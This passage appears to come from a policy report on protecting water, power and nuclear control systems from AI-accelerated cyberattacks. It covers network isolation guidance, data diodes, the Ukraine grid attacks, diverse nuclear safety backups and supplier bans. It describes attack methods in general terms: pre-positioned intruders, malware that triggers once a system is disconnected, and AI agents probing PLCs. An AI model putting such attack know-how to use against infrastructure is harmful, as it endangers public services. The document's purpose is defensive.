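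The checking still takes skilled people. When AISI used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. That was a short exercise on a modern cloud, and old industrial equipment might need more human effort. If a model reports 200 possible flaws and an engineer needs half a day to check each, the work takes 100 days. A single town can't spare an engineer for that long. Siemens could do the work once for everyone who owns an S7-1200, and a national laboratory could do the same for products whose makers have closed.

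Some findings don't need a patch. A utility can remove a forgotten modem, change a default password or tighten a loose firewall rule in an afternoon, without waiting for its annual outage. According to CISA and its British counterpart, attackers mostly exploit weaknesses like these. For a system that changes slowly, a yearly search for bad settings may therefore be more useful than a long list of flaws in the PLC's software.

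This arrangement preserves more separation than just giving vendors early access, provided that people check the results without relying on the same model. The utility can refuse any change, and if the model disappears, the plant keeps running on the last version that passed. But maintenance still involves AI, and a bad fix that passes the tests can reach every utility that installs it. The laboratory also has to keep up with attackers. If it stopped work for two years, the pumps would run as before, but attackers' models would continue to find flaws in the pumps' control program.

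## Disconnecting control systems in an emergency

A utility can normally use remote support, cloud forecasts and AI tools, then disconnect its control system in a crisis. This costs less than permanent separation, but the control system has to be able to run without all the systems and services it disconnects from.

Several governments now recommend this approach. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, began a scheme called CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify in October 2025. CISA launched a US version in May 2026, and in July the two countries and their allies published detailed joint guidance.

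### Planning for intruders who are already inside

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* warns that foreign states may break into infrastructure networks in peacetime so they can disrupt services in a crisis or war. Security specialists call this pre-positioning. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The directorate dates the group's activity to 2021, but The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that it breached some victims' networks as early as 2019. Researchers say Chinese hackers remain deep inside US infrastructure after three years of efforts to remove them.

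CISA asks operators to assume that intruders already have some access to their operational technology, and that vendors, telephone networks and the internet may be unreliable, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that AI's effect on the speed of attacks was a primary concern behind CI Fortify.

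The Australian scheme aims for operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. CISA's target is "weeks to months", and the timeframe in the joint guidance of July is only "an extended period".

Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate explained in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* why the target is three months. A company might manage without a link to its billing system for a week or two, but three months without one would harm the business, so it has to plan ahead to meet the target. The directorate can't enforce the target, and CISA's advice isn't binding either. The law firm Crowell & Moring still expects CISA's advice to matter in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident.

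### The six steps at a waterworks

CISA and ASD's ACSC set out six steps in the July guidance. Our town's utility would start by listing the systems it needs to supply water, which include the PLCs and the SCADA system but not billing. Next it would identify critical customers, such as the hospital, and decide how much water they need each day. A target below normal supply might let the town shut some pumping stations, leaving staff fewer sites to look after.

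The utility then groups its equipment by importance and exposure to attack, and maps every connection to the vital systems, including any modem an integrator has left behind. The fifth step is to build points where staff can cut those connections, and the last is to write and test an isolation plan. Staff should keep a paper copy of the plan, since they might not be able to reach a digital one after cutting the connections.

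Mapping may be the hardest step for many operators. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) searched for intruders at US energy sites in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. It found that owners often had a limited view of their own equipment because outside companies were involved, and that OT networks lacked buffer zones between the control system and other networks.

Isolation for three months also requires supplies. If the waterworks uses 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, it needs 1,800 kilograms for 90 days, and a stock of 600 kilograms would last only 30 days. The agencies warn that operators would compete for fuel, chemicals and technicians in a crisis. If an integrator has three technicians and 12 customers who each need a day's work, it can visit each customer only once every four days.

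Spare controllers are less of a problem. If the town has 50 PLCs and 2% fail each year, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will fail in three months, and one spare would be enough 97% of the time. The memory shortage therefore matters much less for temporary isolation than for a permanent separate track.

### Physical separation and isolation

Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation also requires the control system to keep running once it is disconnected. Suppose a town's control network is physically separate but gets its pumping schedule from a hosted model each evening. The town can't isolate the network for long unless somebody can draw up the schedule by hand.

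Another town might have staff who can schedule pumps themselves, but send its SCADA traffic through a switch in the billing office. The town would have to install a new switch before it could safely cut off the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore treat physical separation as a prerequisite for physical isolation.

The definition covers only active equipment, so a utility may use its own pair of fibres inside a cable that also carries office traffic. The two sets of data stay separate, but an excavator that cuts through the cable will interrupt both.

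Many companies separate networks more cheaply with virtual local area networks (VLANs), which make one physical switch behave like several. The agencies rate VLANs and similar settings as "minimally effective" and accept them only as an interim measure, because an intruder who takes over the switch can change its settings and reconnect the networks.

### Five stages at a transmission company

The guidance includes a plan for a fictitious company that runs high-voltage power lines. The Australian Signals Directorate's diagram shows the company's SCADA system, substation controls and energy management system, which is the software for monitoring and managing the grid. The company disconnects these systems from the outside over five stages. The cuts in the table come from the guidance, while the manual tasks are likely consequences of those cuts.

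| Stage | What the company cuts off | What people then do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for staff and contractors working elsewhere | Engineers drive to the control room or substation to change settings |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Engineers use terminals inside the control network |
| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Staff carry fault reports, meter readings and work orders across |
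| 4 | Lower-priority links to neighbouring grid companies | Operators phone the neighbours about line loads and planned outages |
| 5 | All remaining outside links, including to the system operator that balances the wider grid | Operators report readings and take instructions by voice |

Electricity keeps flowing at every stage because the company disconnects data links but not its power lines. Hosted AI mostly stops working at stage 3, when it no longer receives the company's readings. A maintenance planner would then have to go back to a fixed inspection schedule.

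The last two stages also affect other companies. Without readings from neighbouring grids, the energy management system has to estimate conditions beyond the boundary, and a fault there could overload a line before operators can phone each other. The phones may also fail. According to Industrial Cyber's *E-ISAC releases report on GridEx VII exercise*, the organisers of GridEx VII, a North American grid security exercise in 2023, recommended afterwards that the industry study sturdier data links between control centres and other ways for operators to talk to each other. They also wanted the industry to prepare for a long loss of electricity market data.

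The company should decide in advance what will trigger each stage. Stage 1 has little downside, so a credible warning might be enough. Hutchison describes full disconnection as "probably the last measure of resilience". But if each stage takes an hour to approve and carry out, isolation takes five hours. The AI agents in *PLCBench* needed only about half an hour for each attempt on a controller, so the plan needs a way to go straight to stage 5.

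### Why an apparently separate network stops working

Control systems often rely on equipment and services on the office network. The guidance lists shared routers and switches, storage, virtual machines, backups, login and address services, digital certificates and clocks. An operator might not notice these dependencies until the link is cut, and some failures take weeks to appear. The times below assume common settings and will vary between systems.

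| Service that runs in the office | What happens after disconnection | When |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines or storage | The control network loses any program or file kept on office equipment | At once |
| Name resolution (DNS) | Control-room screens can't find servers they look up by name | Minutes to hours |
| Identity (such as Active Directory) | Staff who haven't used a computer before can't log in | The next shift |
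| Address assignment (DHCP) | Computers lose their network addresses | Within about eight days |
| Certificates | Programs refuse connections when certificates expire | Over several months |
| Time | Clocks drift apart | Over weeks |
| Backups | Nothing, until staff need to restore a failed machine | Any time |

For example, one physical server might run both the SCADA software and the office email as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. If the town disconnects that server along with the office, its operators lose their SCADA screens. If it leaves the server connected to both networks, an intruder may still be able to move from one to the other.

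The slower failures are easier to miss. If certificates last a year and their expiry dates are evenly spread, about a quarter will expire during three months of isolation. Logins can also fail because clocks drift, even at a utility that has built its own login server. An ordinary computer clock may drift by 1.7 seconds a day. Two that drift in opposite directions will be five minutes apart after 87 days, and by default Windows logins stop working when clocks differ by more than that. Grid engineers need clocks to agree to within about a thousandth of a second to work out which breaker opened first during a fault.

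Software licences can cause the same kind of problem. Crowell & Moring report that CISA asks operators to look for recovery procedures that need a licensing server. An engineer could replace a failed control-room computer with a spare and find that its software won't start without licence approval from the vendor's website.

Removing these dependencies means buying and maintaining a second set of servers. A small waterworks could perhaps run its login, name and time services on one or two machines, but somebody would have to keep them working for years before a crisis justified the expense.

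### How a data diode can help, or stop a process

A data diode is one-way because it has no hardware for sending signals back. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by the UK's NCSC and its partners in January 2026, recommends one-way transfer for historian data. The utility copies the historian to a buffer zone, and office staff query the copy. A firewall can do something similar, but one wrong setting could let traffic back in.

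A diode can also stay connected during isolation. The transmission company could keep sending readings to the system operator at stage 5, although instructions would still have to come back by voice. NCSC suggests exempting such data from isolation if losing it could cause national harm or unsafe conditions. A hosted model could keep receiving pump readings through a diode, but someone at the waterworks would have to type in its recommendations.

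The July guidance warns that a badly installed diode can harm operations by "dropping handshakes". In a handshake, two computers exchange short messages before one sends data to the other. Suppose a dosing controller reports each chlorine reading to the historian and waits for a reply. After the town installs a diode between them, the controller's messages can leave but the historian's replies can't return, so the connection never opens. If the programmer set the controller to stop dosing when it can't record its readings, the chlorine pump stops.

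Engineers can avoid this by putting a small computer on each side of the diode. The one on the control side answers the controller, and the one on the office side passes the data to the historian. The controller gets its replies, but they no longer prove that the historian has received anything. The town has to test the arrangement before relying on it, then monitor it for missing readings.

A diode controls only the direction in which data flows, so one that lets files into the control network will also let in malicious files. The NCSC advises against using two diodes, one in each direction, with ordinary software managing the exchange, because this recreates the two-way connection.

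### Costs the guidance admits

Isolated systems miss security patches. This matters less while outsiders can't reach them, but the unpatched flaws will be exposed when the systems reconnect. If a control-room program has ten newly published flaws a year, two or three will accumulate over three months, and attackers will have had time to prepare to exploit them. The utility should install the fixes before it reconnects, using a USB stick or another removable device to bring them in.

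Removable media can carry infections, and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, spread partly through USB drives. Operators can scan each drive on a dedicated computer first, but the agencies note that this computer may not be getting updates either. Isolation may also leave a security company that normally monitors the network remotely unable to see anything unless a diode still carries the logs to it.

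Many utilities can't achieve full physical isolation at every site, according to *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) from WaterISAC, the US water sector's security information-sharing body. A water system with tanks spread over a wide area may depend on phone company lines to monitor them. CISA and its partners tell such operators to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device.

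Encryption protects the readings but doesn't help if the phone network fails. On 8 July 2026, an outage at Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, interrupted data and calls, including emergency calls, for millions of people. It also disrupted regional trains in Victoria. Suppose 12 of our town's sites use such a network, and each needs two visits a day that take 40 minutes each, including the drive. That is 16 hours of work a day, or 180 eight-hour shifts over three months.

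### Tests and real disconnections

No operator has publicly shown that it can run in isolation for three months. CISA is assessing infrastructure operators under its scheme, but Andersen wouldn't say how many it had assessed or where.

The largest North American exercise, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a discussion exercise the next day. The American Public Power Association reports that more than 370 organisations took part. They practised their emergency plans against a simulated attack. This helps participants learn whom to contact, but it can't reveal problems that take weeks to appear, such as a certificate that expires in the seventh week. *Does practice make perfect?*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory on full-scale power system exercises, mentions gaps in how people carry out even the best plans under pressure.

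Short tests are also little evidence that a control system can run in isolation for long. Suppose a hidden dependency has a 1% chance of stopping the system on any given day. A two-day test would succeed 98% of the time, but the system would run for 90 days without stopping only about 40% of the time.

In the clearest real case, attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies in May 2023. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* reports that several went into "island mode". DK Havenergi explains that these companies disconnected their IT systems and ran their facilities manually, although The Record's article describes island mode as leaving the main electricity grid. The attackers had gained access to control systems in some cases. The public apparently noticed nothing. These reports don't specify how long the isolation lasted.

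The attackers had come in through flaws in firewalls from one manufacturer, Zyxel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure*, they may have known about some of the flaws before Zyxel disclosed them. A utility that planned to isolate itself by changing a firewall's settings would have been relying on a device the attackers controlled, so unplugging a cable is safer.

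In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution after a breach of its office IT, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate cites the case as evidence that the company's IT and operational technology (OT) depended on each other. Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand during the Russian attacks of 2015 and 2016, but iTnews notes that they were improvising.

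CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal its dependence on the others. A waterworks could do this for a day each year. To find failures that take longer to appear, it could set the clock forward three months on a test copy of the control system and see which licences and certificates stop working. This wouldn't test whether staff could keep going for three months, and they may well become exhausted before the equipment fails.

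### AI-made components and flaws already installed

Isolation blocks new software, so no vendor can add an AI feature or send a faulty update during those three months. It doesn't change anything already installed. PLC code that a contractor wrote with a chatbot will keep running, with any mistakes it contains. A small model built into a controller may also keep running, but it will get no corrections. If the town disconnects in August, a model trained mainly on summer demand could be producing poor recommendations by November.

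An attack may not need a connection either. An intruder can plant malicious code years ahead and set it to act on a certain date or after a day without outside contact. In the second case, disconnecting would trigger it. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that Industroyer 2, malware used against Ukraine in 2022, carried exact values for the substation it targeted. Code with that much built-in information has little need for instructions from its makers.

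A dormant flaw shared by a thousand isolated utilities can still stop all of them on the same day, and the vendor can't log in to repair them. So although isolation prevents common-mode failures that arrive over the network, it can prolong those that start inside the equipment.

The Australian scheme pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild. The directorate recognises that malicious actions may "trigger after isolation occurs", so it tells operators to keep tested, offline backups of firmware, settings and procedures. With these, the waterworks could wipe an infected control-room computer and restore it without outside help.

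A backup also preserves any mistakes already in the system. If the contractor's AI assistant shortened a pump's restart delay in March, a backup from April will restore the shorter delay. If intruders have had access since 2019, every backup made since then may contain their changes. The utility can keep older copies, preferably with the original installation files, but the older the copy, the more legitimate changes an engineer has to repeat by hand. This might take a day for a PLC with a short program, but it could take weeks for a control-room system with ten years of changes. Meanwhile, the operators would have to run the town's water without that system.

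## Analogue, manual and older digital systems as a fallback

Some critical systems already have a simpler fallback for when their computers fail, such as a crew that closes circuit breakers by hand, a mechanical part, or a computer designed in the 1970s. These fallbacks have worked in real attacks, but only where people still knew how to use them.

### Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015 intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at 27 or more substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers also wiped computers and loaded malicious firmware onto the devices that carried commands to the substations. Operators therefore couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered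 their screens. (E-ISAC shares security information among North American power companies, and SANS is a training company.)

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts the outages at one to six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair. The companies were still running their networks under constraints two months after the attack, and Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* reports that they went without automation for almost a year.

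The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit one transmission substation near Kyiv. Engineers again switched to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour. Investigators later found malware that could open breakers without a human operator. Dragos estimates the malware could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 attackers 45 minutes the year before. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the malware's role in the outage as only "possibly true", because the grid company hadn't confirmed finding it.

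The attackers may also have planned for crews to restore power manually. Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents. Crews who closed the breakers by hand would then have reconnected unprotected lines. That part of the attack failed, apparently because of a programming mistake.

The three Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 recovered quickly because they had kept a manual method of operation and crews who could use it. American politicians credited this older technology, and the office of Senator Angus King wrote that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on it. Their account leaves out the role of automation. E-ISAC and SANS point out that the companies were attractive targets because they had automated their networks enough for someone to open many breakers remotely.

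Many breakers in other countries can also be closed by hand, but a more automated grid may not have enough people to do it. Suppose a crew needs an hour to reach a substation, check it and close the breakers. Ten crews would need three hours to restore 30 substations and 30 hours to restore 300, although malware can attack 300 almost as quickly as 30.

The company also has to run the substations until its control system works again. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for weekends and holidays, so 30 sites would need about 150. Ukraine's grid companies operated under constraints for months, but a company that has run its substations unstaffed for decades might struggle to find that many qualified people.

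### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho wanted to know whether the American grid could use the same kind of fallback. Their first bill got a hearing but didn't pass, and they reintroduced it in January 2017. *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2017) describes a "retro" approach that would replace some computer-connected devices with analogue or human-operated ones. An intruder would then have to touch the equipment to interfere with it.

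The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources approved a later version in July 2019. That December, Congress included the act in the defence authorisation for 2020, according to *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2019). The act set up a two-year pilot in which national laboratories would work with energy companies to look for new classes of vulnerability and test technology such as analogue devices. A working group would evaluate the results and write a national strategy, and the energy secretary would report to Congress. The act didn't require utilities to install anything.

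The Department of Energy set up a task force to carry out the act. In 2022 it published a list of vulnerability categories for industrial control systems and a National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy. The strategy is mainly about teaching engineers to consider cyberattacks when they design equipment, with much less about bringing back analogue controls.

The department doesn't appear to have published test results for analogue devices, and no utility is publicly known to have installed one because of the pilot. The law that Geer supported to keep an analogue option therefore hasn't shown what that option would cost or how well it would work on a modern grid.

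### Engineering out the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which helped develop the 2022 strategy, had already developed a more selective method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. The method grew partly out of Aurora, a 2007 test in which the laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by cyberattack. A program rapidly opened and closed the circuit breakers while the generator was out of step with the grid, putting destructive strain on the machine.

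A power company may fear this kind of damage more than a blackout. *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides from the Austrian research centre SBA Research, quotes the head of a Florida power company as saying "I can deal with disruption". He couldn't handle the destruction of equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as transformers.

The method has four steps. For a power station with a steam turbine, they might go like this:

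1. The team chooses an outcome the company couldn't tolerate. Here, the turbine spins so fast that it tears itself apart, and the station closes for a year.
2. It maps everything that controls the turbine's speed, including sensors, controllers, engineers' laptops and the vendor's updates.
3. It plans the attack as an intruder would, working out what access and information would be necessary.
4. It looks for a change that prevents the damage even if the attack succeeds.

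One such change, an example from SBA Research, is to add a weight on a spring to a turbine's shaft. As the shaft turns faster, the weight moves outwards. At the highest safe speed it trips a valve that releases the steam, and the turbine slows down. The device contains no software, so it works equally well whether an intruder, a mistake in AI-written code or a bad instruction from an AI model caused the excess speed.

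The spring protects the turbine but doesn't keep it running, so the station still stops producing electricity. Mechanical trips can also stick, and a full test requires running the turbine too fast. Many plants have replaced them with electronic trips, which are easier to test. A plant could keep both, but it would have to maintain two devices.

The analysis takes skilled engineers a lot of time, so companies use it only for a few critical functions. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that 29% used this or related methods when planning how to keep industrial systems running after a disaster.

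### Diverse backups in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators go further and require a backup that works differently from the main system. A digital safety system in a reactor often has four identical channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and shuts the reactor down if two of them detect a problem. This protects against a broken sensor, but all four channels run the same program, so a single software error could make them all fail together.

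In 1993 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adopted its policy on software errors that disable a digital safety system in every channel. The plant's owner has to assume that such an error happens, then work through each accident the plant is designed to survive. If the result would be unacceptable, the plant needs another way to do the safety system's job that the same error is unlikely to affect. This can be an ordinary control system of good quality, or an operator if there is enough time to act. The control room must also have displays and manual controls, independent of the safety computers, for the most important safety functions.

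The principle is older than digital systems. On 25 February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both of the same type and with the same maintenance problem, failed to open when the safety system ordered a shutdown. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. In 1984 the NRC required reactors to have extra shutdown-related equipment that was diverse from the existing trip system.

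Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has one protection system that runs on computers and a second that uses magnetic logic, which has no software. The designers of the new reactors at Hinkley Point C added a safety system without computers in response to objections from the British regulator.

A second system is expensive because engineers have to design it, prove that it works, test it regularly and keep spare parts for it, and operators have to train on both systems. The second system can also shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. If one false alarm every ten years keeps a 1,000-megawatt reactor offline for two days, the owner loses 48,000 megawatt-hours each time, worth $2.4 million at $50 per megawatt-hour.

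The rules may also discourage owners from replacing old equipment, since a plant that keeps its analogue safety system avoids much of the analysis. In 2023 the NRC agreed to let owners use risk calculations to argue for less than a full diverse backup in some cases. This makes upgrades easier, but the calculations depend on estimates of shared failures, which are usually uncertain.

A town couldn't afford a nuclear-style safety system for its pumps, but a simpler backup may be enough. A float switch in the tank, wired directly to the pump motor, can start the pump when the water gets low and stop it when the tank is full. It can't schedule pumping around electricity prices or send an alarm to a phone. But it would keep the water flowing if every PLC of one make failed at once, provided the wiring bypassed the PLC and an electrician had tested it recently.

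### The floppy disks of nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and order or forbid the use of nuclear weapons. It is probably the closest thing the United States has to a permanent separate track. In 2016 government auditors reported that part of it, a messaging system for nuclear forces, still ran on 1970s IBM Series/1 computers and used eight-inch floppy disks.

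By June 2019 the Air Force had replaced the disks with secure solid-state storage, but it had not replaced the whole system. The system's age ruled out most ordinary attacks. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the unit that maintained it, told the news site C4ISRNET that "you can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address". This overstates the protection, because Stuxnet reached computers that weren't on the internet.

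Keeping the system running required specialists who could repair old circuit boards instead of ordering new ones. A military with one essential system and a large budget can pay for this, but few utilities could do so for hundreds of controllers, even before the shortage of older chips.

The military is now modernising the rest of its nuclear command system. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that new command, communications and early-warning systems would cost about $79 billion over ten years. The planned Sentinel missile also includes new launch centres and a new communications network. The new equipment will be easier to repair, but it will contain modern chips and much more software, so flaws from the commercial supply chain could enter in more ways.

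General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wanted to use AI in modernising the nuclear command system. In October 2024 he said that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make them itself. Under that rule a machine could not order a launch, but AI would still be part of nuclear command.

### What pledges of human control cover

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The table compares the scope of the two commitments.

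| Use of AI | US policy of 2022 | US–Chinese statement of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a launch | Requires a human | Requires human control |
| Sorting sensor data for missile warnings | Requires a human if the step is critical to informing the president | Not mentioned |
| Designing chips or writing code for the equipment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Planning maintenance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

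The American wording is broader, but it doesn't define which actions are critical. Suppose a model removes false signals from satellite data before officers see them. A human is still involved, because an officer decides what to report, but the officer can't judge any signal the model has removed.

In June 1980, warning displays at American command posts began falsely showing Soviet missiles on their way, in numbers that kept changing. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The officers could reject the warning because they had a second source that didn't pass through the faulty chip. If one AI model had processed both the displays and the sensor data, they might have had no independent source to check.

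Promises about other weapons are looser. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. A US-led declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, included a line on human control of nuclear weapons in its first version of February 2023, but not in the final version that November.

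A ban on AI in components would be much harder to verify than a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions. Countries won't let rivals inspect their nuclear command software, and even a system's owner may not know whether a chip supplier used AI. Similarly, at a waterworks, a rule that a person must approve every change to the chlorine dose is useful, but it doesn't keep AI out of the sensor that measures the chlorine.

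### Lost skills and missing parts

Industrial companies have some experience of running plants by hand. In March 2019 ransomware shut down computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium maker. Many plants switched to manual operation, and some retired workers came back to help. Output in the worst-affected division initially fell to about half. The company could still supply some of its customers, but a waterworks running at half its usual output would have to choose which users to leave without water.

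Manual methods are also slower when a supplier's system fails. In September 2025 an attack disabled Collins Aerospace's airport check-in software, and staff at several European airports checked passengers in by hand. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) says the failure caused cancellations and delays for weeks. The company sells equipment for isolating industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such failures, but the airports clearly had no manual method that could handle normal traffic.

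Spare parts for analogue equipment can run out before the skills to operate it do. SBA Research warns that suppliers are dropping analogue products and their spares as they move to digital ones. Older digital systems can also be hard to keep separate. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd (*New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026) that some legacy systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. An old control system that a utility keeps as a backup may have come to depend on the office network over the years.

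### How many operators could run by hand

In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 people who work in industrial security, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's summary of the OT Cyber Coalition's November report. The coalition used this figure, the most quoted on manual operation, to argue for more resilience.

The other 85% would not necessarily have to stop. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the question was whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control. Another 34% said they were partially capable, 40% didn't know, and the remaining 11% presumably includes those who said no. Excluding those who didn't know, a quarter said they were fully capable.

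The respondents may not be the best people to ask about manual operation. Zorz describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals. According to Christopher, the most common jobs in the 2025 survey were security analyst, security manager and security architect. A security analyst might not know how well the operators on shift can run a plant by hand. The survey also covers many industries, so the share for waterworks could be higher or lower. Seven security vendors sponsored it, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

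Senior executives were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, 38% expected production to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems if the company's office IT were fully compromised, 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls, and none expected a halt. Hinton notes that SANS doesn't say how many executives answered, and that they were asked a different question. Losing office IT is also a milder problem than losing the control system.

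In 2023, 56% of respondents told SANS that they had documented and practised a plan for running control systems in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. But such a plan may cover only a few hours or a small part of the plant. SecurityWeek reports that in the 2024 survey, organisations that tested more often were more confident about manual operation. Only 29% of the 2026 respondents tested their resilience plans at least annually, and 16% had never formally tested them.

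Many real outages also last much longer than two days. According to Hinton, 31% of ransomware incidents caused between eight and 30 days of downtime, and 11% caused one to three months. So in at least 42% of these incidents, a plant that could run by hand for only two days would have stopped well before its systems came back.

Many organisations depend on very few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Suppose two people at our waterworks know how to run it by hand, and each is ill, on holiday or out of reach 20% of the time. Neither would be available on about 15 days a year. Even when both were available, they would have to alternate twelve-hour shifts for as long as the failure lasted.

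Frontline staff often miss the rehearsals too. According to Zorz, the executives said their industrial exercises required someone from office IT security in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%.

A waterworks could test how well it runs by hand over a weekend, with the automatic controls ready to take over if something goes wrong. If it needs three people on duty at all times, a 48-hour test would take 18 eight-hour shifts. Meeting the Australian target of three months would take 810 shifts, or about 13 people working full time. A small town could probably staff the weekend by paying overtime, but for three months it would need to train people from other jobs or borrow them from neighbouring towns, which might need their own staff to run pumps by hand.

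## Excluding suppliers by law and building national alternatives

A town has little influence over who makes its equipment, but a national government can ban a supplier and order operators to remove equipment they have already bought. The United States, Britain, China and Russia have all tried this on a large scale. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much a supply chain separate from frontier AI might cost and how long it might take to build, although all four were trying to exclude another country's companies rather than AI.

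### Huawei and ZTE in American networks

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese makers of telecom equipment, such as the radios on mobile phone masts. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), another House committee called their equipment a threat to American networks in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Under a 2019 law, the government pays smaller carriers to remove it.

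The approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*, this covered about 39.5% of each carrier's costs. The rest of the money became available only after Congress passed another law in December 2024. Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

In June the telecom regulator reported that carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects (42%) (FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026)). It had approved about $1.5 billion in claims. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that 26 companies received more time.

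About 35% of carriers told the FCC that they had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Fewer blamed labour shortages, bad weather or slow permits. The supply delays grew worse during the memory shortage, when telecom companies were already warning about the cost of maintaining their networks. Demand from AI companies may be slowing the removal of Huawei equipment, although the FCC doesn't connect the delays with AI.

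The same $4.98 billion, divided equally among the 50,000 American community water systems, would give each about $100,000. That might be enough to replace the controllers in a small town, but not a city's control system.

### Huawei in Britain's 5G networks

In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove existing equipment by 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reports that US sanctions on Huawei prompted the decision and that ministers expected it to delay 5G by up to two years. The expected cost was £2 billion, according to The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027*.

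The government made the policy legally binding on 35 operators in 2022, with intermediate targets. After July 2023, Huawei could supply no more than 35% of the equipment in 5G access networks, which connect phones to masts. ISPreview (2024) reports that BT's mobile company met this target but that BT missed the end-of-2023 deadline for its core network, which directs calls and data. The government had already extended that deadline by 11 months. BT had expected to spend about £500 million on the removal between 2020 and 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics.

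Vodafone expects to finish replacing its old Huawei equipment by mid-2027. One of its executives told Data Center Dynamics that the work had slowed its 5G rollout considerably, because engineers have to replace the old equipment at a site before they can add 5G. A water utility would have the same problem if it had to change its controllers before it could connect a new pump.

The public can't check how much Huawei equipment remains. The telecom regulator, Ofcom, collects progress reports for the responsible minister. When asked for a list of breaches by the four big mobile companies, Ofcom replied that it didn't hold one (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

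The ban also left Ericsson and Nokia as the main suppliers of British mobile networks. The government set aside £250 million in 2020 to attract other suppliers, since a flaw in one company's equipment could now affect more of the country. Excluding a supplier can increase β, the share of failures with a common cause, even when that supplier was itself a risk.

### China's Document 79

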